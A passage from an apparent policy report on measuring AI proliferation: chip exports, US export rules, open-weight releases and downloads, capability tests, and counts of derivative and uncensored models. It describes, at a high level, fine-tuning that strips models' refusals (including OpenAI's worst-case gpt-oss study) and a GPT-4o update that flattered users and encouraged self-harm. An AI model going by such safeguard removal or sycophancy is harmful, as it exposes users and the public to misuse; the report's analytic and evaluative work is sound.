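| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 560,000 |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |

You and colleagues give an interval of 450,000 to 620,000, which excludes two of the three other estimates. They prefer SemiAnalysis because it provides more detail and knows the industry, so their interval depends on that choice being right. They suspect that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei got the main piece of silicon for many Ascends from TSMC in Taiwan, and the chips' memory also came from abroad. Anyone counting such chips must decide whether they are domestic production or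 imports, and SIPRI faces the same kind of question when a country assembles tanks from foreign kits.

Old chips cause a smaller error for now. A data centre chip probably lasts three to six years, but You et al. add up sales since 2022 without subtracting chips that have failed or been retired, so their total measures cumulative sales rather than the stock of chips in use. The difference is still small because sales have grown so fast. Nvidia's revenue from AI compute rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, so even if every chip sold in fiscal 2023 had already been scrapped, the world total would fall by only a few per cent. The error will increase once sales growth slows.

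In the short term, the figures are more likely to overstate the compute in use than to understate it. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chips to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and months can pass before anyone switches them on.

### The American rules and the data they produce

Two sets of rules from 2026 determine most of what American companies may sell. Under the January rule, BIS considers applications to export chips to China case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for more powerful chips, and it applies the same presumption to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. An exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

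The second set took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper sees. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

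Compute counts as significant under the rule at a combined TPP of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, a small number for a data centre. BIS applies the limit to each data centre, or to a group of centres that share work over a network. As the rule is written, an operator could therefore offer Chinese customers 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without reaching the limit. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop.

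In principle, these rules will produce better data than anyone has had before. Under the January rule, an applicant must tell BIS how many units it has shipped in the United States, give each chip's specifications and list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The November rule adds the reports on shipments to the five countries and requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

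Outsiders will see little of this, because US law keeps export licence applications confidential. Even if BIS published its totals, they would measure authorisations rather than deliveries, the same weakness as in the State Department's arms figures. For example, the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of it, so American permission was a poor guide to what Chinese companies received.

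If Chinese companies respond to the November rule by buying Huawei chips or renting compute from operators below the threshold, recorded exports will fall by more than China's compute does.

### Does compute indicate danger?

Chip figures are useful for tracking dangerous capabilities only if those capabilities depend on chips. There is a good case that the most advanced ones do. Researchers have found that general-purpose models improve fairly predictably as developers increase their size, training data and training compute. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If chips achieve 40 per cent of their rated speed, a common figure for large training runs, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform that many operations. The same number of H20s would need more than five years.

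Chip limits can constrain frontier training only if they restrict the total number of chips as well as the quality of each one. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that a buyer could match a training cluster of Nvidia's best chips by using more B30As, a weaker Blackwell chip that Nvidia planned for China, and that this would cost only about 20 per cent more.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) reject the idea that danger rises with compute. In their view, governments count chips because chips are easy to count, then mistake the count for a measure of the threat. They point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese researchers created a dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, and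 such a model needs little compute. Other researchers showed that an AI system built for drug discovery could generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds.

The military examples are convincing about weapons guidance, but they have little bearing on help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The drug-discovery case is more relevant because it involves chemical weapons and a specialised system, but an attacker with a list of toxic molecules would still have to make one, which is difficult. The evidence on hacking so far supports the opposing view, since the models that solved AISI's hardest network test came from a developer with access to an enormous amount of compute.

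Gupta and Reddie also note that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export rules. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same basic processing speed. The United States banned its export in October 2023. DeepSeek's success may therefore reflect where the original limit was set more than whether compute matters.

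However, their argument grows stronger over time, because the falling costs that Toner describes let developers with fewer chips catch up. Compute still affects how much the holder of a capability can do with it. An attacker with 10,000 chips can run many more copies of a hacking system at once than an attacker with eight.

As an alternative, Gupta and Reddie propose testing which harmful tasks a system can perform on which hardware, and revising the export limits whenever the results change. If a model running on a few mid-range chips could find serious software flaws by itself, regulators would know a limit aimed at giant clusters was too high. The tests would have to measure practical skill, since a model can correctly answer questions about chemical precursors without being able to plan a workable synthesis. Regulators would also still need data on who owns the mid-range chips, which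 are cheaper, more numerous and harder to trace than the chips researchers count today.

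## Releases of open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Developers announce their releases, so outsiders know the supplier and the date, but both outsiders and the developer know much less about the recipients.

An open-weight release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights that August and could not have withdrawn in the same way. By the time the paper was written, gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month.

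Hardware limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to TechInformed. If each parameter takes up one byte, just holding the model requires 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people can only rent access from a company that runs it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release still reaches every kind of actor at once, from ordinary users to organisations with a developer's resources. A professional team can also remove a model's safeguards and republish the result for people who could not have done so themselves.

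Even government investigators can struggle to identify the recipients of open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. They obtained information from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that much of the use was hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

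The release date can also be ambiguous. The Chinese developer Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened the model to more users, and finally published the weights. A statistic on open-weight releases should use the date the weights were published, since only then could people run the model without Z.ai's involvement.

### Counting releases

The simplest measure is the number of releases, but the total depends on what counts as a release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found 1.88 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It excluded those with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 models that accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks only about 1,500 prominent language models. Even this list counts models from the same product line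 separately, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has 66.

A size threshold would exclude most of the minor releases. It would also separate models that a simple count treats as equal. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were about 400 times larger than others. But size has become harder to define, because many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it could fall on either side of a 100-billion-parameter threshold, depending on which number is counted.

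Training compute reflects how much work went into a model as well as its size. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Training a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US executive order. A count of releases above that threshold would leave out such a model, although Casper and colleagues describe R1 as close to the frontier. A lower threshold would include it, but developers do not always disclose how much data they used, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

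### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Downloads seem closer to a count of recipients, but a computer can add a download without receiving any part of the model. A model may consist of dozens of files, and Hugging Face avoids counting each one as a separate download. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain "query files", by default a small configuration file that describes the model and contains no weights. A request that only asks for information about the file also counts.

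Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. It counts every GGUF file, so a user who downloads a folder containing ten versions of a model adds ten to the count.

The public figures also count the same user repeatedly. For datasets, Hugging Face partly corrects for this by counting everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. It has no such rule for models. Organisations can get counts of unique downloaders only for their own models, and only as a paid extra.

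Automated systems therefore add many downloads to the totals. Programmers often set up servers to test their software whenever they change it, and each test may request a model again. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, test it with a tiny model called OPT-125M, which Longpre and colleagues found had many downloads but hardly any real users. A test server that requests a model 200 times a day adds 6,000 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads the same model once and offers it to 10,000 employees adds only one.

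Hugging Face's download count misses copies that people get from cloud companies, which store popular models on their own machines, and from other sites that many people use, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Developers can also raise the count deliberately. Software Mansion's *Function* documents a command for raising it when an app fetches one of the company's models. This may be justified, since downloads inside an app could otherwise go uncounted, but it means that two equally popular models can have different totals because of how programmers wrote the software around them.

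Researchers can also misread download counts. In *Model download statistics*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a researcher asked why some models' totals fell from one day to the next. The likely reason was that the default figure covers only the last 30 days. Hugging Face also has an all-time figure, but users in another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, noticed that it sometimes fell too and could not establish why.

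### Downloads by country and developer

Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of each model per user per day. For their main comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps requesting old models. Lambert and Brand used the less precise totals, but their data run to March 2026. They cover only language models, whereas Longpre and colleagues also include other models, such as image generators.

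| Origin of the model | Longpre and colleagues: share of downloads, models created August 2024 to August 2025 | Lambert and Brand: cumulative downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 17.1% | 1,150 million (56%) |
| United States | 15.8% | 723 million (36%) |
| Europe | about 5% | 163 million (8%) |
| International or online groups | 23.8% | not tracked |
| Unaffiliated users | 33.8% | not tracked |

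China is ahead of the United States in both datasets, but the first has no country for more than half of all downloads. Its leading uploader, with 16.4 per cent, was lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for a desktop program. DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent and Qwen 4.6 per cent. Longpre and colleagues also calculate shares that credit the original model's developer. SIPRI faces a similar choice when one country builds another's design, and it credits the designer.

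In Lambert and Brand's data, downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. Chinese downloads rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion a year later, while American downloads rose from 177 million to 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Other Chinese models had about 210 million, far fewer than the American total.

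About three quarters of these downloads were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax together.

The series also has a break, because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from the later data. China's lead grew from 23 million to 428 million after that change, so automated requests may explain part of the increase. They probably don't explain all of it, because Chinese models also gained share on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many different models. Among the most used open models there, the Chinese share of the text processed rose from 2.8 per cent to over 70 per cent in 14 months. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter unrepresentative, since it attracts people who want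 models that are hard to reach elsewhere. The data therefore seem reliable on the direction of the change but not on its size.

Comparing models of similar size removes some of the distortion. Lambert and Brand do this with a measure they call relative adoption, on which gpt-oss-120b had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for its size class. But popularity is still a poor guide to danger, because a criminal group needs only one copy. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was more capable than previous open models. According to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it had a tenth as many downloads after a month as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

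### Putting a value on a release

SIPRI multiplies the value of one weapon by the number delivered. A model release has no meaningful delivery count, but analysts could still assign it a value based on what the model can do in tests.

CAISI already combines the results of many tests into one capability level per model. It uses a method adapted from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that models can be compared even if they took partly different tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

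ratio of the odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If the weaker model solves a task 20 per cent of the time, its odds are 1 to 4. The stronger model's odds are then 10 to 4, so it succeeds about 71 per cent of the time.

These levels can be compared between models but not added up, because the scale has no natural zero. A total would also make little sense because ten equally skilled models do not make an attacker ten times as skilled, whereas ten fighter jets are more useful to an air force than one. A more useful statistic would be the highest level that any open model has reached in hacking or biology, perhaps recorded separately for models that run on a laptop and models that need a data centre.

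Evaluators also have to choose which version of the model to test. A newly released model may refuse to help with an attack, but its users can retrain it to comply.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous other people could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and has millions of dollars to spend on compute, but could not train such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then acted as this adversary, using the company's own best training methods.

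The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which produced a version that refused almost nothing and was as capable as before. They then trained the model further to make it as good as possible at hacking and at biology, with web access for biology.

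They compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues used four of their own tests, which covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding mistakes in published protocols, long written answers about biological threats, and troubleshooting protocols that experts had written for the test. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge and scored below it on the other three. It generally scored highest among the open models, but its lead was mostly small or within the margin of error. It was clearly ahead only on troubleshooting, where the original gpt-oss also clearly beat the other open models. The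 retrained model did better than human experts on the written answers but worse on finding mistakes in protocols.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The hacking results were less striking. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones. Its score rose slightly, but chance could explain the gain, and it remained below o3's. In a second test, no model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and stopping too early, which extra hacking practice did little to correct.

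Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models in the comparison, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have understated the danger of gpt-oss itself, because they had limited training data and gave the model fairly simple tools. OpenAI was also assessing a product it wanted to release. Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

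### The most that anyone could extract

Tse and colleagues would make this approach the rule. They argue that an open model's danger should be judged by the greatest capability a well-resourced actor could extract by retraining it, rather than by what it can do on the day of its release. Their argument carries some weight because the framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, whose own models it would cover.

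There is a strong case for ignoring a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have undone even safeguards designed to resist retraining, usually within several hundred training steps. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The adversary OpenAI imagined had a far larger budget, but also wanted to make the model more skilled.

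It is harder to restore knowledge that a model lacks than its willingness to answer. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable defences. If it works, two models that refuse the same questions can have quite different values, because only one of them may have the hazardous knowledge. It does not always work. OpenAI halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. A model that lacks some knowledge may also be able to look it up.

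The public tests of leading Chinese models by government institutes do not go as far as OpenAI's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the American models' external filters but left every model's built-in refusals in place. It did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

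For hacking, this omission may not matter much. CAISI checked GLM-5.2's safeguards on ten attack-building tasks, and the model refused none of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but complied when the testers asked again. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The gpt-oss results suggest that retraining a model on hacking puzzles might not raise its score much, though newer models could respond differently.

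UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot had published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32 per cent for Kimi K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own earlier report put GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on the same test, so differences of a few points between reports mean little. Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of its target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

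The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That success matters more than the average for judging the worst case, because an attacker can often try again. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected targets.

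These values go out of date quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee said that by September the US standards institute NIST had identified a newer Z.ai model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. An American developer reported that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. An old model's value can also rise, because users can give the same weights better tools. A model's value would therefore need a date and a description of the test, whereas SIPRI can set the value of a new fighter once.

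The values for biology are much less certain. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of the model's safeguards than of its usefulness to someone making a weapon.

### Added risk

Many people argue for measuring a model's marginal risk instead of its total capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond what is already within reach. On this view, a new release changes little if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, and a government that counted every capable release as a new danger would count the same danger many times.

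Restricting open-weight models would not stop people from removing the safeguards on closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the service that lets customers fine-tune it. But a company that runs a closed model can inspect what customers train it on, ban them and repair the weakness, and it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

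Marginal risk also depends on the baseline used for comparison. The retrained gpt-oss added little to what other open models could do in August 2025, but it would have added a great deal to what was available two years earlier. Zhang warns that evaluators often struggle to agree on a baseline. If each developer compares its model with the latest open release, the baseline rises with each release.

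Small additions can accumulate across releases. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous skills, and the next four releases score 43, 42, 46 and 49. Measured against the best model already available, they add 3, 0, 3 and 3 points. If the test has a margin of error of 4 points, each developer can honestly report that its release made no clear difference. Yet the best available score has risen by 9 points, well outside the margin.

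Wallace and colleagues acknowledged in their own study that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them making a large jump, so they advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. They add that the acceptable level of risk depends on how well society can defend itself, which may improve as defenders use the same models.

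A statistic could report how much each release improved on the best earlier open model, and how much that earlier model had improved on a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2025. Economists similarly use the prices of one year to compare output over decades. The tests would have to be hard enough to remain useful for several years, which is longer than AISI's simulated networks have lasted.

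## Fine-tuned and modified copies of released models

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other people modify them and upload the results, which are called derivatives. A government that tracks only the original releases may miss derivatives with weaker safeguards or greater capabilities, so it makes sense to count those too. Researchers have counted hundreds of thousands of derivatives, but it is much less clear whether the totals help measure the danger.

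### Kinds of derivative

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of derivative and count how many of each were on Hugging Face in February 2026.

| Kind | What the modifier does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the model's weights further on new data | 243,502 |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged | 270,177 |
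| Compressed copy | Stores the weights less precisely, so that they take up less memory | 124,908 |
| Merge | Combines the weights of several models without further training | 14,455 |

An adapter works only with the original model. A compressed copy works alone, usually behaves much like the original, and runs on cheaper hardware. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is too much for a single H100, but only 35 gigabytes at four bits each.

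### Family trees

Researchers connect derivatives to their originals through the metadata that uploaders supply. Hugging Face has a field for naming the parent model, but uploaders do not always put the name there, so Wei and colleagues searched each model's tags first and then several other fields. They found a usable parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29 per cent. The other 71 per cent include new models as well as derivatives whose uploaders did not mention a parent, and researchers cannot tell the two apart from the metadata alone.

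The parent field is optional and nobody verifies it, as *modelDNA* (2026) points out. An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field empty. *modelDNA* describes a tool that compares samples of the weights, which often keep traces of their parent even after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Somewhat like mirror data in trade statistics, this check doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty, but it works only on weights researchers can obtain.

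*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Its 18 direct children were 5 fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had children. Some other lines ran to nearly 40 generations.

Models further down a family tree tend to be less well documented. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives had descriptions with wording typical of automatic generation. They also warn that changes to Hugging Face's website affect what people report. If the site or a popular program starts filling in the parent field automatically, the number of recorded derivatives will rise even if people modify no more models than before.

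Merged models raise the same attribution problem as jointly built fighter jets. Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B descends from both a Google model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a count by model family could credit it to either company or to both. That choice can also affect national totals. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes an August report by Hugging Face, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models.

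### The largest families

Qwen models have more derivatives than any other developer's, but published counts differ. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. It puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. In the same month, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives.

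Alibaba may have included other websites or used a looser definition. The definition makes a large difference. According to an earlier Hugging Face post, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, by mid-2025 more than 113,000 models on the site used Qwen as their base, while more than 200,000 had Qwen in their tags.

Hugging Face's own figures are also hard to reconcile. The increase from 113,000 to 151,448 is about 38,000. But the August report gives a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day for the first seven months of 2026, which alone comes to between 38,000 and 45,000. That would leave no growth for the second half of 2025, when Qwen was already the most popular base. Either uploaders deleted many models or Hugging Face changed how it counts.

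New derivatives are a better measure of trends than the accumulated stock. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the stock would have noticed this change much later.

### Few derivatives matter to anyone

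Fewer than 5 per cent of the derivatives in Wei and colleagues' data have any recorded descendants. Even when a derivative does have some, people mostly keep building on its parent.

Downloads are similarly concentrated. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models from each week over five years, 2,875 models in all, and found that they accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. The AI Wire reports that by August 2026, 1.5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, and 85.6 per cent of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

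The last figure implies that about 426,000 models have at least 200 downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier. Lifetime downloads should not fall, so the two sources must define them differently. Both still support the view that a typical derivative has hardly any users.

The exceptions are often compressed copies. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. The original developer publishes few of these copies. The AI Wire counts 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, of which Qwen published 54.

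### Models with their safety training removed

Several teams have tried to count the modified copies whose makers deliberately removed the original's tendency to refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs, an AI security company, published the most detailed count in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant.

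The remaining 12,360 entries were 3,471 original modifications, 8,164 compressed copies of modified models, 547 merges and 178 datasets. A headline could therefore report about 3,500 or about 12,000 "uncensored models". The smaller number is closer to a count of separate modifications, while the larger one better reflects how easy the models are to find and run.

Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. A keyword search also finds only models whose uploaders advertise the changes they made.

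Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They started with a small set of known examples and trained a program to find similar models through the links between them. They identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models, and counted 872 uploaded in March 2025 alone. 10a Labs found an average of only about 89 original modifications a month before November 2025. Lin and colleagues may have included many compressed copies, but the two series differ too much to be combined into one trend.

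10a Labs also cites Sokhansanj, who found 8,608 such models and tested how they responded to unsafe requests. They complied with 74.1 per cent of the requests, so a model's label is an imperfect guide to its behaviour.

The models that Lin and colleagues found had an average of 15,461 downloads, but the downloads were spread unevenly. The tenth most downloaded model had 2.6 million, so the top ten must account for at least 14 per cent of the total.

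The number of original modifications rose to about 338 a month after an automated tool appeared in late 2025, according to 10a Labs. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended the modified models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, before the surge in modifications, so anyone estimating the number of users from the number of models would have dated the growth too late. 10a Labs attributes the earlier rise in applications to the models becoming easier to install.

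Takedowns can also distort the counts. Original modifications had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, usually uploaded by someone else. Three accounts published 52 per cent of these copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 models. A count of entries on the site would fall, although the copies people already downloaded still exist.

### Image models of real people

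*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted image models that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. It covered every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing such models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and a single user had uploaded 975 of them.

Hawkins and colleagues then took 15,349 models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families, on both Civitai and Hugging Face, and judged from each name and description whether the model was meant to depict an identifiable person. About 2,080 were, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. They found no sign that the people depicted had consented. Fewer than 200 of the 2,080 models were on Hugging Face, so a study of that site alone would have missed nine tenths of them.

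The larger count depends on uploaders tagging their models honestly. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some uploaders already disguise sexual models to stay within the websites' rules. If a site banned all models of real people, many uploaders would presumably drop the "Celebrity" tag, and the count would fall more than the actual number of such models did.

A simple count makes more sense for adapters that depict specific people than for language models without safeguards. Each adapter that depicts a new person creates a new potential victim, but the thousandth uncensored version of the same language model gives users very little that the first did not. Both counts leave out models that people make and share privately.

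### What a derivative should count for

As an invented example, suppose a model has 1,000 derivatives and researchers test them all for hacking skill. The original model refuses most of the tasks and scores 5 out of 100. With only its refusals removed, it scores 30.

| Kind of derivative | Number | Downloads | Average score | Gain over the original as released | Gain over the original without refusals |
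|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copies | 600 | 800,000 | 5 | 0 | none |
| Fine-tunes and adapters for ordinary tasks | 290 | 150,000 | 9 | 4 | none |
| Versions with safety training removed | 100 | 49,000 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Fine-tunes for hacking | 10 | 1,000 | 38 | 33 | 8 |

The ordinary fine-tunes gain a few points because even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues note.

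If every derivative counts equally, compressed copies make up 60 per cent of the family and hacking models 1 per cent. Weighting by downloads raises the compressed copies' share to 80 per cent and lowers the hacking models' share to 0.1 per cent. Weighting by gain in skill removes the compressed copies from the count and ranks the ten hacking models first.

As with marginal risk, the size of that gain depends on the baseline. A novice who can't remove refusals without help gains 33 points from the best uploads. A skilled group could have reached 30 points on the day of the release, so it gains only 8. In either case, it would be a mistake to add up the gains of all 1,000 models, just as it would be to add up CAISI's capability levels. The highest score and an estimate of how many people can run the model that achieved it are more informative than the sum.

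Suppose a capable group privately trains another version that scores 55. It would matter more than all the others but would not appear in the table. A count of uploads would also miss OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* already uses a crude weight, counting a derivative only if it has more than five downloads. This is a sensible way to exclude abandoned uploads when measuring popularity, but it would also exclude a dangerous model that three people had downloaded.

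SIPRI's fixed percentages for used and refurbished weapons may not be a better solution, because they would give the ten hacking models little weight. If a compressed copy counted for 40 per cent of an original and every other derivative for 66 per cent, the invented family would count as 504 originals. The hacking models would contribute 6.6 of these, and the 600 compressed copies would contribute 240.

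Such percentages are tolerable for weapons because a used tank is normally worth more than scrap and less than a new tank. A modified copy of a model can be far more dangerous than the original or add nothing to it, so the errors are less likely to average out.

To justify a fixed weight, researchers would need to randomly sample each kind of derivative from several model families and test each sampled model against its parent, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. They would also need to repeat the tests as new generations came out. If nearly all compressed copies scored within a few points of their parents, a single weight for their skill would be reasonable, but it would be close to 100 per cent, not 40. Researchers would need to estimate separately how many more people can run the compressed copies, based on what hardware people own.

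A count of dangerous capabilities probably shouldn't give every fine-tune the same weight. Most fine-tunes have nothing to do with hacking or biology, and even those that do may not clearly improve on the original, as with the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned for hacking. An average weight across all fine-tunes would be near zero and would hide the few that matter.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

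Regulators also have to decide when a modified model counts as new, because someone must then take legal responsibility for it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a person who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, the modifier must document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

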